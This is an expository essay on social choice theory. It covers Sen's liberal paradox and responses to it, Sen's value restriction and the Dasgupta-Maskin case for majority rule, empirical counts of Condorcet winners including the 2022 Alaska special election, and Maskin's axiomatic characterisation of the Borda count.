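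Preferences also become relevant again when we ask whether someone has violated a right. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a society that has just given women the right to go out unescorted. A husband plans to punish his wife if she does so, although the law forbids him to, and she stays at home. He has violated her right if she stayed only because she feared him, but Pattanaik and Xu doubt that he has if she would have stayed at home anyway. The permitted actions and the couple's behaviour are the same in both cases, so only her preferences can distinguish them.

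Whether an act violates a right can also depend on its motive. An employer may be free to fire a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. A list of permitted physical actions can't include this restriction unless it describes the reason for the firing, or what the employer would have done if the worker had chosen another faith. Some rights don't raise this problem. If you owe someone $50 and they demand it when it is due, you violate their right by not paying, whatever your reasons.

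### Trading rights by contract

Prude and Lewd could escape their dilemma by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both prefer this to what happens when they act separately. Gärdenfors argued that rational people would form such coalitions whenever everyone gains, so the outcome would always be efficient.

McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, identify two assumptions behind this argument. The first is that rational people never pass up an enforceable agreement that benefits them all. The second is that an agreement, once made, binds the parties in everything they do afterwards. They give an example in which the second fails.

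A mineowner wants an unemployed worker to attend a particular church. The worker would rather not go, but he would if it got him a job. The owner wants to hire him only if he attends. Both therefore prefer "employed and attending" to the present situation, in which he has no job and doesn't attend. Now suppose that he can't sign away his freedom of worship, and that neither of them can end the employment contract alone. Once hired, he would stop going to church. The owner foresees this and doesn't hire him, so they stay in the present situation even though both would prefer him employed and attending.

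If the worker could bind himself to attend, the inefficiency would disappear. So the contract reply works only for alienable rights, which a person can give up or transfer. Whether a right should be alienable is a separate moral question. Many people would accept some inefficiency to keep employers from buying their workers' religious observance.

Sen doubted that Prude and Lewd would make their contract. He pointed out in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that a person can prefer an outcome without wanting to bind someone else to produce it. Lewd might decide to read a book he enjoys rather than spend his time making Prude read one that Prude hates. *Rights: Formulation and Consequences* (Sen 1996) suggests more generally that thinking about the paradox can affect how people form their preferences when their lives are interdependent.

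Even if they signed, Prude would have every reason to leave the book closed and say that he had read it. To enforce the deal, someone would have to watch him read and make sure that Lewd never did. Sen thought that this kind of policing would itself threaten liberty. I find this the most convincing part of his answer, because it

 applies even if both men sincerely want the deal.

A sale is easier to enforce than a promise about reading. Writing for Econlib, Pedro Schwartz, a former student of Sen's, supposes that Lewd owns the only surviving copy of the book and sells it to Prude, who locks it away unread. At a suitable price, both prefer this to Lewd reading the book. But there may be no such price, and the sale adds money, which creates alternatives that were not in Sen's example. It also depends on there being only one copy, and it would not help with Dan's walls or Eve's sleeping position.

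Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed in 1987 that people trade the rights themselves. Suppose Prude decides whether Lewd reads the book, and Lewd decides whether Prude does. Prude then sets the group's ranking of "nobody reads it" above "Lewd reads it", and Lewd sets its ranking of "Prude reads it" above "nobody reads it". These rankings agree with their shared preference, so there is no cycle. However, each man now controls a choice in the other's private life. Gotoh and her co-authors deny that this approach deserves to be called a libertarian solution.

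### Waiving a right that would backfire

Gibbard's own solution requires no contract. A person's right lapses if using it would let others, through their own rights or a unanimous preference, bring about an outcome the person likes no better than the one the right was meant to prevent. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes this as a reformulation of liberalism consistent with Sen's other conditions.

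Gibbard illustrated his rule with a story about marriage, which *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (Mapping Ignorance, 2020) retells with new names. Alice's first choice is to marry Bob, her second is to marry Charlie, and her last is to stay single. Bob would most like everyone to stay single, but he would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. Charlie doesn't mind either way. Bob has a right not to marry Alice, and Alice has a right to marry Charlie, since he is willing. If both use their rights, Alice marries Charlie, although she and Bob would both prefer to marry each other. Under Gibbard's rule, Bob loses his right not to marry Alice because using it would lead to the outcome he likes least, so he marries her.

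The rule also breaks the shirt cycle. Fay loses the right to change from white to blue when Gus is in blue, because Gus could then change to white, leaving her with her fourth choice. Gus loses the right to change from white to blue when Fay is in white, for a similar reason. The two remaining rights don't form a cycle, and the group can choose either outcome in which Fay wears white.

Gibbard removes the conflict by making rights give way. Prude and Lewd have the same pattern of preferences as Bob and Alice, so Prude loses his right not to read the book and has to read it. In Sen's 1976 solution, by contrast, a liberal Lewd ends up with the book. Gibbard's result seems reasonable for Bob, who might well propose once he had thought about Charlie, but much less reasonable for Prude. Since the rankings are the same, a rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases alike.

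Another difficulty is that a right in Gibbard's formal system lapses because of what people prefer, whether or not they have agreed to give it up. Bob uses his freedom if he decides to propose, but he loses it if a town clerk infers from his rankings that he has waived his right to stay single.

### Other kinds of freedom and disagreement

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom, on which you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. A servant with a kind master is not free in this sense, because the master could change his mind. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), by Christian List, shows that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and faces a version of the same paradox.

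List argues that republicans also have more trouble escaping the conflict. Someone who wants only to avoid interference can point out that it disappears when people have no preferences about each other's private lives. But if Lewd can read his book only because his neighbours happen not to care, his freedom depends on their attitudes, and republicans object to that dependence.

Dietrich and List extend the paradox from preferences to judgments about what is true. Suppose the town lets a geologist decide whether the riverbed is soft, and an engineer decide whether a bridge would sink on a soft riverbed. The geologist thinks the riverbed is soft but that a bridge would hold. The engineer thinks a bridge would sink if the riverbed were soft, but that it is firm. Both expect the bridge to stand, but if the town defers to each of them on their own subject, it must conclude that the bridge will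 sink.

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees each alternative in the same way. *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (Chung 2018) drops this assumption. Fay may regard a blue shirt as a matter of taste, for instance, while Gus regards it as a show of support for a political party. They could then disagree about whether two outcomes differ only in Fay's private affairs, and so about whether the choice is hers. Chung finds that as perspectives become more diverse, it can quickly become impossible to find a social choice that respects everyone's basic rights. Some people had hoped instead that taking such differences into account would soften Sen's paradox.

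## A three-candidate primary: when majority rule gives a consistent answer

Condorcet's example and Sen's theorem on rights both end in a cycle. But majority voting produces a cycle only when voters hold a particular mix of preferences, so people can disagree without causing one. In 1966, Sen identified a condition on preferences that is enough to prevent cycles. Maskin and Dasgupta later based a general defence of majority rule on the same condition, and Maskin and Sen have jointly recommended the rule for American elections.

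Their campaign began with Donald Trump's victories in the 2016 Republican primaries. Trump fell short of a majority in each of the first 17 states he won, and in Arkansas he won with 33%. Maskin and Sen (2016), in *How Majority Rule Might Have Stopped Donald Trump*, argued that a single opponent could well have beaten him in most of these states. They illustrated this with made-up percentages for Trump, the Ohio governor John Kasich and the Texas senator Ted Cruz. Maskin later adapted the example, replacing Cruz with the Florida senator Marco Rubio:

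| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality rule, with 40% of first places against 35% for Kasich and 25% for Rubio. The head-to-head results are different:

- Kasich beats Trump by 60% to 40%.
- Kasich beats Rubio by 75% to 25%.
- Trump beats Rubio by 75% to 25%.

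Majority rule therefore ranks Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third. Trump wins the primary only because the 60% who prefer Kasich to him split their votes between Kasich and Rubio. Rubio is a spoiler. He loses heavily to both rivals, but if he withdrew, his supporters would move to Kasich, who would win.

Instant runoff would elect Kasich here because it eliminates Rubio first. If Rubio's group had 35% of the voters and Kasich's 25%, Trump would win instead, as the bridge did in the larger town.

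### Sen's value restriction

The majority ranking in this primary is transitive, and it would stay transitive if the three groups had almost any other sizes. Sen (1966) explained why in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*. His condition, value restriction, requires every set of three alternatives to include one that no voter ranks best of the three, one that no voter ranks worst, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. The alternative and the position can differ between sets. If the condition holds and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting produces a transitive ranking.

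This version assumes that no voter's ranking contains ties. Elsholtz and List (2005) prove it in a few steps in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*. Sen's original theorem allows ties. For each set of three alternatives, voters who are indifferent among all three are not counted, the number of remaining voters must be odd, and an alternative that ties for two positions counts as occupying both.

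The primary satisfies value restriction twice over, since nobody ranks Kasich last and nobody ranks Rubio second.

The theorem holds because any two majorities have at least one voter in common. Suppose that majorities preferred Trump to Kasich, Kasich to Rubio, and Rubio to Trump. Some voter would belong to the first two of these majorities, and so would rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio. By the same reasoning, another voter would rank them Kasich, Rubio, Trump, and a third would rank them Rubio, Trump, Kasich. Across these three rankings, each candidate comes first once, second once and last once. So if at least one candidate is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last, there can't be a cycle. With more candidates a cycle could be longer, but Elsholtz and List show that it would always contain a cycle of three.

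An even number of voters can cause a different problem. Suppose only Rubio's and Kasich's groups vote, in equal numbers. All these voters prefer Kasich to Trump, but Rubio ties with both candidates, so the result is not transitive. Kasich still doesn't lose to anyone. In a large electorate, exact ties are too rare to matter much.

The best-known case of value restriction is single-peaked preferences, for which Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule works. Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be placed along a line so that each voter likes candidates less and less as they get further from the voter's favourite in either direction. With three candidates, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. The primary fits this description, with Kasich in the middle.

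Black also identified the winner. If voters are lined up from left to right by their favourite candidates, the middle voter's favourite beats every other candidate. If a rival is to the left, for instance, the middle voter and everyone further right vote against that rival. In the primary, Trump's 40% are at one end and Rubio's 25% at the other, so the middle voter supports Kasich.

The other two forms of value restriction also have natural examples. If a town must put a landfill along a road and each resident wants it as far from home as possible, the middle of any three sites is nobody's favourite. In the French presidential election of 2002, polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. An electorate can therefore be bitterly divided and still have consistent majorities.

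Value restriction is sufficient but not necessary in a particular election. If 60% of voters share one ranking, the majority ranking is theirs, even if the other 40% hold the two rankings that would complete a cycle.

Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik (1969) asked instead which lists of permitted rankings ensure that majority rule gives a consistent answer, however many voters hold each ranking. They allowed ties in voters' rankings and any total number of voters. To guarantee only an alternative that loses to no other, every set of three must satisfy value restriction or one of two other conditions. The first, limited agreement, requires everyone to consider some alternative at least as good as a particular other one. The second, extremal restriction, requires that if anyone ranks Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third, everyone who prefers Rubio to Kasich has exactly the reverse ranking. When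 no voter has ties, any set of three that meets either of these conditions also satisfies value restriction.

Majority rule is guaranteed to give a fully transitive group ranking for any number of voters only if preferences satisfy extremal restriction. The primary violates this condition because Rubio's supporters rank him first, Kasich second and Trump last. This is why an equal split between Rubio's and Kasich's groups produced an intransitive result.

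### The rule that works on the most domains

Value restriction shows when majority rule is consistent, but another rule might still do better. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) compared voting rules by the domains on which they meet five criteria. A domain here is the set of all profiles that voters can form from a given list of rankings. The criteria are the Pareto principle, anonymity, neutrality, independence and generic decisiveness. Independence here means that a winner must still win if a losing candidate drops out. Generic decisiveness requires a single winner except when voters split in certain exact proportions.

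The exception is needed because anonymity and neutrality force a tie when voters split evenly between two candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin let each rule fail at a finite number of exact ratios between the voters who prefer one candidate and those who prefer another, and they assume an electorate so large that such exact ratios almost never occur. Majority rule needs only one such exception, the even split. These exceptions don't cover Condorcet's cycle, because it persists when the percentages change slightly.

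They then worked out when three familiar rules meet all five criteria. One is the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their position in each voter's ranking.

| Rule | What must hold for every three candidates | Does the primary satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | All voters agree on which one is best, which is worst or which is in the middle | No |
| Plurality rule | There is one whom nobody ranks first | No |
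| Majority rule | The permitted rankings don't include a Condorcet cycle | Yes |

When no voter ranks candidates as tied, the condition for majority rule is the same as value restriction. Dasgupta and Maskin's main theorem is that if any rule meets the five criteria on a domain, majority rule does too.

To see why, suppose that some rule meets them on a domain that includes the rankings of Ann, Ben and Cara, who formed the cycle over the bridge, the ferry and the tunnel. Suppose also that the voters are divided into 100 equal blocs, and that one bloc alone always loses to the other 99. By anonymity and neutrality, this holds for every bloc and all alternatives.

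1. Give one bloc Ann's ranking (bridge, ferry, tunnel), another Ben's (ferry, tunnel, bridge) and the other 98 Cara's (tunnel, bridge, ferry).
2. Only Ann's bloc prefers the bridge to the tunnel, so the bridge would lose to the tunnel alone. By independence, it can't win the three-way vote. The ferry can't win either, since only Ben's bloc prefers it to the bridge.
3. The tunnel must therefore win, and by independence it also beats the ferry alone. But two blocs prefer the ferry to the tunnel, so two blocs lose to 98.
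4. Give Ben's ranking to one more bloc and repeat the argument. Three blocs now lose to 97, then four to 96, until 99 blocs lose to one.

This contradicts the assumption that one bloc loses to 99. If one bloc always wins instead, the same steps lead to the opposite contradiction. So no rule can meet the criteria on a domain that contains a cycle, and majority rule meets them on every other domain.

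Any rule that departs from majority rule on one of these other domains also fails on some domain where majority rule succeeds. Suppose a rule chooses the ferry over the bridge when only 40% prefer the ferry. Now suppose 40% rank the options tunnel, ferry, bridge, another 20% rank them tunnel, bridge, ferry, and the remaining 40% rank them bridge, tunnel, ferry. The ferry can't win, because everyone prefers the tunnel. The bridge can't win either, because by independence it would then also beat the ferry when those were the only two options, and the rule chooses the ferry in that case. The tunnel therefore wins, and by independence it also beats the bridge head to head, with 60% support. The rule has chosen the option with 40% support in one pair and the option with 60% support in the other, which violates neutrality once the domain includes the rankings needed to compare the two cases.

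Dasgupta and Maskin call majority rule "essentially" the unique best rule because another rule does equally well by their measure if it picks the same candidate whenever there is a Condorcet winner and differs only in a cycle.

The theorem's conclusion depends on which criteria it includes. Without independence, plurality rule and the Borda count would satisfy the rest on every domain. A dictatorship would do so if anonymity were dropped, and a rule that requires a two-thirds majority would do so if decisiveness were dropped. Someone who rejects independence therefore has little reason to accept the conclusion.

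A more practical difficulty is that a single voter with an unusual ranking can put the electorate outside a restricted domain. Among millions of voters, each possible ranking of three candidates will be held by somebody. Horan and Osborne avoid this problem by restricting the profiles directly, to all those with a strict Condorcet winner. They show that on this domain, only the rule that elects the Condorcet winner satisfies independence and the three conditions of May's theorem. No rule satisfies them all on domains that are more than slightly larger. The important question is therefore how often real elections have a Condorcet winner.

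### Adding resistance to strategic voting

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, added a sixth criterion, strategy-proofness. A rule satisfies it if no group of voters can misreport their preferences and get a result that all of them prefer. Together with decisiveness, this rules out methods that use grades. For example, a voter who honestly grades two candidates 8 and 7 out of 10 would do better to report 10 and 1.

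Majority rule satisfies all six criteria on any domain without a Condorcet cycle. In the primary, voters who would gain if Trump won instead of Kasich already rank Trump above Kasich, so they cannot give Trump more votes against Kasich by misreporting their rankings.

No other rule satisfies all six criteria on any domain. Suppose that in a two-candidate race, a rule lets 40% of voters prevail over 60%. A third of the majority could then pretend to support the other candidate. Their own candidate would now have 40% of the reported votes and would win, so they would gain by lying. Independence extends the result to races with more candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin also prove it when only very small groups can coordinate their lies. If independence is dropped, more than one rule can meet the remaining criteria. In *Elections and Strategic Voting*, a 2019 draft of the same work, Dasgupta and Maskin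 found that with three candidates, only majority rule and the Borda count do so on domains where no candidate is always at the top or bottom of voters' rankings.

These results assume that voters can report only rankings that belong to the domain. In a real primary, the 40% of voters who favor Trump could falsely rank Rubio above Kasich. Rubio would then beat Kasich by 65% to 35%, while Kasich would still beat Trump and Trump would still beat Rubio. This would create a cycle, so no candidate would win by majority rule.

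In such cases, Dasgupta and Maskin choose at random from the smallest set of candidates who each beat every candidate outside the set. Here that set contains all three. They count the lie as unsuccessful because it might elect Rubio, whom Trump's supporters like least. This assumes that those supporters are quite cautious. A Trump supporter who sees little difference between Kasich and Rubio might prefer a one-in-three chance of Trump to a certain Kasich victory.

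### How often real elections produce cycles

A candidate with more than half of the first choices is the Condorcet winner, so the informative elections are those in which nobody has a majority. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) collected ballots from 182 American elections for *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* and found that most of instant runoff's known flaws rarely appeared. The exception was that some winners lacked a majority of all ballots, because many voters had ranked neither finalist.

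In a guide to Condorcet voting, the election law scholar Edward Foley and Maskin (2025) count 185 elections in this research that had no first-choice majority. All but two, a Minneapolis city council race and an Oakland school board race, had a Condorcet winner. They also summarise results from Australia, Britain and the American Psychological Association.

The largest recent collection is in *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), which tests a new voting method on nearly 2,000 elections and more than 20,000 internet polls.

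| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked-ballot elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 536 |
| Scottish elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 1,056 |
| State and local elections in New South Wales without a first-choice majority, 2015–2023 | 155 | 154 |
| Leadership elections in British organisations, mainly trade unions | 87 | 87 |
| Presidential elections of the American Psychological Association | 12 | 12 |
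| Internet polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Cycles are rare in political elections, but not in every kind of group decision. More than a quarter of the internet polls had no Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin also point out that none of the political elections they cite used Condorcet's method. If those elections had used it, people might have voted differently, and different candidates might have run.

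Instant runoff also elects the Condorcet winner nearly every time there is one. Todd and Volić found only two American elections in which it did not, one of them in Alaska.

### Alaska, August 2022

On 16 August 2022, Alaska held a special election to replace Don Young, its long-serving US representative, who had died in office. It was the state's first election under instant runoff, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and the more moderate Nick Begich.

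*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) gives the first choices on 188,582 ballots: 75,799 for Peltola (40.2%), 58,973 for Palin (31.3%) and 53,810 for Begich (28.5%). Begich was therefore eliminated first. Of his supporters, 27,053 had ranked Palin second, 15,467 Peltola second, and 11,290 nobody else. With those second choices added, Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

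Begich would have beaten either Peltola or Palin in a two-candidate race. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) puts him ahead of Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and ahead of Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin would have lost to either opponent but, like Rubio in the primary, she determined which of the others won. Without her, Begich would have been elected.

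The same analysis found two stranger effects, which we can check from the ballots. Suppose about 5,200 of the people who voted only for Palin had put Peltola first instead. Palin would have been eliminated before Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to about 84,650, so Peltola would have lost because of the extra support. Now suppose instead that 5,200 of those who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home. Begich would again have won, which these voters would have preferred to the actual result.

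About 4% of voters ranked Begich last of the three, so preferences were not quite single-peaked. Value restriction also failed, because every possible ranking appeared on some ballots. There was still no cycle, because so few voters ranked Begich last.

Begich was the majority's choice over Peltola only among voters who ranked one above the other. His 87,859 votes against her were 52.5% of those ballots but 46.6% of all ballots, because another 21,272 people voted for Palin alone and gave no preference between them. When Peltola won again at the regular election that November, she was the Condorcet winner, as Clelland (2023) notes in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*.

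### The case for changing the rules

Maskin and Sen want American primaries to elect the Condorcet winner. Voters would rank as many candidates as they liked, and any they left out would tie for last. In a cycle, the two candidates with the most votes across all the pairwise contests would go to a runoff. This tiebreak would stop Trump's supporters from winning with the false ranking described above. Adding up the percentages gives Trump 115, Kasich 95 and Rubio 90, and Kasich then beats Trump in the runoff.

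Maskin and Sen (2017), in *The Rules of the Game*, extended the proposal to presidential elections. They think primaries would be the easiest place to start, since the parties could change their own rules. They also argue that vote splitting does harm before anyone votes, by discouraging candidates from running. Michael Bloomberg and Bernie Sanders stayed out of the 2016 general election, probably because each feared taking votes from Hillary Clinton and helping Trump.

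Foley and Maskin propose an open primary that sends three candidates to a general election under Condorcet's method. Voters would mark a preference in each pair instead of ranking the three, so anyone could read the winner from the three totals. Their example is the 2022 Senate race in Ohio. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, retired, and J. D. Vance beat the Democrat Tim Ryan. Foley and Maskin estimate that Portman would have received only 16% of first choices against these two, but would have beaten Vance by 54% to 46% and Ryan by 60% to 40%.

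The main objection is that the change would seldom matter. The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos examined hundreds of instant-runoff elections and found that Condorcet's method would have produced nearly all the same winners. Instant runoff also gives some protection against very bad results, because it can't elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, except through a tie. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, tried four other definitions of the weakest of three candidates. In most of their models, instant runoff elected such a candidate at most 5% of the time, and they found few cases in real elections. The rate exceeded 20% in some simulations, mainly those with extremely polarised voters.

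Foley and Maskin reply that these studies leave out centrists like Portman, who don't run because they expect to lose. This is a good reason not to treat existing elections as a fair test, but it isn't evidence that many centrists would run and win under another rule. The Ohio percentages are an educated guess. The objection is also much weaker for primaries that still use plurality rule, where a divided field can easily elect someone most voters would reject.

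Strategic voting can create a cycle. Foley and Maskin show that this would have happened in Alaska if 12% of voters, all Peltola supporters, had falsely ranked Palin above Begich. Under Black's method, which elects the Borda winner when there is a cycle, Peltola would then have won. Maskin and R. Robinette designed a different tiebreak. It scores each candidate by the number of different rankings that put the candidate first, ignoring any ranking submitted by fewer than 4% of voters, and eliminates the candidate with the lowest score. Moderates tend to score well because their supporters disagree about who should come second. In the Alaska case, this tiebreak would eliminate Palin, and Begich would still beat Peltola.

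The tiebreak works only when preferences are close to single-peaked. Its designers chose the 4% threshold using data from Alaska and Maine, so it would need testing elsewhere. It may also be hard to explain to voters why the number of different rankings should decide an election.

Steven Brams, a political scientist, argued in reply to the 2016 article that approval voting would be simpler. Each voter marks every acceptable candidate, and the one with the most marks wins, so there can't be a cycle. In *The Merits of Approval Voting*, Brams expected that Trump would have done much worse under this method. It might not have helped Begich in Alaska, where Clelland estimates that Peltola would probably still have won. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff.

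Approval voting also makes voters decide tactically where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. But it lets them show something of how strongly they feel, which a head-to-head count doesn't record. Maskin's later case for the Borda count starts from this weakness of head-to-head counts.

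## Ranking by points: Maskin's weaker independence criterion

With three alternatives, the Borda count gives three points to each voter's first choice, two to their second and one to their last, and ranks the alternatives by total points. The method violates independence, and critics usually hold this against it. Maskin thinks that the fault lies with independence. His argument starts from two profiles over the alternatives x, y and z:

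| | 45% of voters | 55% of voters | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | x, z, y | y, x, z | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| Second profile | x, y, z | y, x, z | 245 | 255 | 100 |

In the first profile, for every hundred voters, x gets 3 × 45 + 2 × 55 = 245 points and y gets 3 × 55 + 1 × 45 = 210, so x ranks above y. In the second, the 45% swap y and z, which gives y another 45 points, for a total of 255, and puts y above x. No voter has changed their ranking of x and y, so the reversal violates independence.

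Maskin would permit it. The usual argument for independence, that it keeps out spoilers, doesn't apply here because nobody ranks z first in either profile, so z doesn't split anyone's support. The position of z may also be informative, since voters who rank z between x and y probably see a wider gap between those two than voters who rank them next to each other.

### Reading strength of preference from a ranking

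Suppose a voter values the three alternatives at 10, 6 and 0, and an observer doesn't know which number belongs to which alternative. If the voter ranks z between x and y, x and y must have the values 10 and 0, a gap of 10. If z comes last, the gap is 4, and if z comes first, it is 6. For any other three numbers, the gap is also largest when z is in the middle, so an observer who sees z there should expect a larger gap between x and y.

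This inference assumes that the alternatives are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the ranking, the observer thinks any set of values is equally likely to belong to the alternatives in any order. Without this assumption, the inference can fail. For example, if the voters who put z in the middle were mostly people with mild opinions about everything, their gaps might be smaller than other people's. Maskin defends the assumption by noting that a society may choose its rule long before it knows what it will vote on, when nothing yet distinguishes x from z.

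Rankings support no other inference of this kind without further assumptions. For example, we can't tell from them whether the gap between x and y is wider when z is above both or when z is below both. Maskin relies on rankings anyway because he sees no dependable way to measure strength of preference directly.

### Modified independence

Maskin weakens independence just enough to let a rule use this inference. His modified independence (MIIA) requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person ranks them in the same order in both profiles, with the same number of alternatives between them. Arrow's version requires this even if the number in between changes. In the example, the 45% go from placing one alternative between x and y to placing none, so modified independence allows the reversal.

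In *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020), Maskin had used a weaker version, in which the alternatives in between must be the same ones, not just equally many. Donald Saari proposed the counting version in the 1990s, as the philosophers Holliday and Pacuit note in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2021).

Modified independence still excludes plurality rule. Suppose Rubio's supporters in the Republican primary move him from first to last. He isn't between Kasich and Trump on anyone's list before or after the change, so the group must rank those two the same way both times. But under plurality rule, Trump is ahead of Kasich before the change, and Kasich is ahead after it with 60% of the vote.

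If Rubio's and Kasich's groups swap sizes, runoff voting fails for a similar reason. Kasich misses the runoff, and Trump wins it. But if Rubio's supporters then move Rubio to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich wins outright with 60% of the vote. Instant runoff gives the same two results.

### The theorem

The last two criteria are ranking consistency and continuity. Ranking consistency requires that if every district of an electorate produces the same ranking, with no ties, the alternative at the top also comes top when the districts count their votes together. Continuity requires that if x is at least level with y at profiles arbitrarily close to a given one, x is also at least level with y at that profile.

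Maskin's theorem is that a rule satisfies continuity, unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency if and only if it is the Borda count. The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, none of whom ranks two alternatives equally. The list omits the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship because they follow from the other criteria. *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024) presents the result as a way out of Arrow's theorem, because exactly one rule satisfies the criteria once one of them is weakened.

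The theorem needs all seven criteria, since dropping any one of them lets in another rule.

| Rule | The only criterion it violates |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | Unrestricted domain |
| Runoff and instant runoff | Modified independence |
| Borda count in which some voters have more weight | Anonymity |
| Borda count with extra points for one alternative | Neutrality |
| A tie among all alternatives at every profile | Positive responsiveness |
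| A points rule that gives extra weight to larger camps of voters | Ranking consistency |
| Borda count with a different result at certain exact ties | Continuity |

Some of these departures can be reasonable. Shareholders have votes in proportion to their stakes, and some procedures for amending a constitution favour the status quo. But almost every voting method in use satisfies the criteria other than modified independence, so modified independence separates the Borda count from its usual competitors.

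A 1974 theorem by the mathematician Peyton Young had already singled out the Borda count, but with a much stronger consistency criterion. Young required that whenever several districts have the same winner, the combined electorate must have that winner too. Together with unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality, this criterion is enough to force a rule to award points by position. Maskin's criterion applies only when the districts agree on the entire ranking, and even instant runoff satisfies it.

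### The proof for a Condorcet cycle

The central idea of the proof is easiest to see when every voter has one of the three rankings from the town's Condorcet cycle:

- Ann's camp: bridge, ferry, tunnel
- Ben's camp: ferry, tunnel, bridge
- Cara's camp: tunnel, bridge, ferry

The proof compares the bridge with the ferry.

1. If each camp has a third of the town, the bridge and the ferry must tie. Suppose instead that the bridge ranks above the ferry. Rename the bridge "ferry", the ferry "tunnel" and the tunnel "bridge". By neutrality, the ferry now ranks above the tunnel. But the renaming only turns Ann's ranking into Ben's, Ben's into Cara's and Cara's into Ann's. By anonymity, this makes no difference, so the ferry ranks above the tunnel in the original profile as well. A second renaming puts the tunnel above the bridge, which completes a cycle. Starting with the ferry above the bridge leads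 to the same contradiction.
2. Ann's and Cara's camps both place the bridge directly above the ferry. By modified independence, moving voters from one of these camps to the other can't affect how the town ranks the two. The bridge and the ferry therefore tie whenever the two camps together have two thirds of the voters, however those voters divide between them.
3. By positive responsiveness, the bridge ranks above the ferry if the two camps have more than two thirds, and below it if they have less.
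4. The Borda count gives the same answer. Each voter in Ann's or Cara's camp gives the bridge one point more than the ferry, and each voter in Ben's gives the ferry two points more. The totals are equal when the first two camps together outnumber Ben's by two to one.

Majority rule would put the threshold at one half.

On these profiles, the order in which a voter ranks the bridge and the ferry already determines how many alternatives lie between them. Modified independence is then equivalent to Arrow's independence, and the Borda count satisfies both. This is consistent with Dasgupta and Maskin's proof that no rule meets their criteria on a domain with a cycle, because their independence criterion requires a winner to keep winning if a loser drops out. The Borda count fails this requirement. If Ann's camp has 60% of the town and Ben's has 40%, the ferry beats the bridge by 240 points to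 220, but without the tunnel, the bridge would win by 60% to 40%.

For the general case, Maskin takes any profile at which x and y have equal points and splits it into pieces that are symmetric enough to force a tie. For example, in one kind of piece, half the voters rank x two places above y and the other half do the opposite. Ranking consistency lets him recombine the pieces, but it covers only rankings without ties, so he first shifts each piece slightly in favour of x and then slightly in favour of y. As the shifts shrink to nothing, continuity implies that x and y tie. Positive responsiveness then determines how x and y rank at every profile where their points differ.

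The Borda count involves comparisons between people, although none of the seven criteria refers to them. One voter who ranks x two places above y cancels two voters who rank y one place above x. With three alternatives, exchangeability gives this ratio some support. In the example with values of 10, 6 and 0, the gap between x and y is 10 when z is in the middle and averages 5 when it isn't, and any three values give the same two-to-one ratio. But to weigh one voter against another this way, we also have to assume that their values are comparable, which we can't establish from rankings.

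### Why the theorem needs ranking consistency

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy all of Maskin's criteria except ranking consistency. One of them puts voters with Ann's, Ben's or Cara's ranking in one camp and voters with the reverse of one of these rankings in another. It adds up the Borda points within each camp and multiplies the totals by two plus the camp's share of the electorate, so a voter in the larger camp counts for slightly more.

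This rule satisfies modified independence because the positions of any two alternatives in a voter's ranking determine the voter's camp. For example, voters who rank the bridge one place above the ferry, or the ferry two places above the bridge, are in the first camp, and all others are in the second.

Gendler gives an example with 31 voters, which fits the following district:

| Number of voters | Ranking | Camp |
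|---|---|---|
| 19 | Bridge, ferry, tunnel | First |
| 8 | Ferry, tunnel, bridge | First |
| 4 | Ferry, bridge, tunnel | Second |

Under the Borda count, the first camp favours the bridge by three points and the second favours the ferry by four, so the ferry wins by one point. But the first camp has 27 of the 31 voters, so Gendler's rule multiplies its three points by about 2.87 and the second camp's four by about 2.13. The bridge then wins by 8.61 to 8.52.

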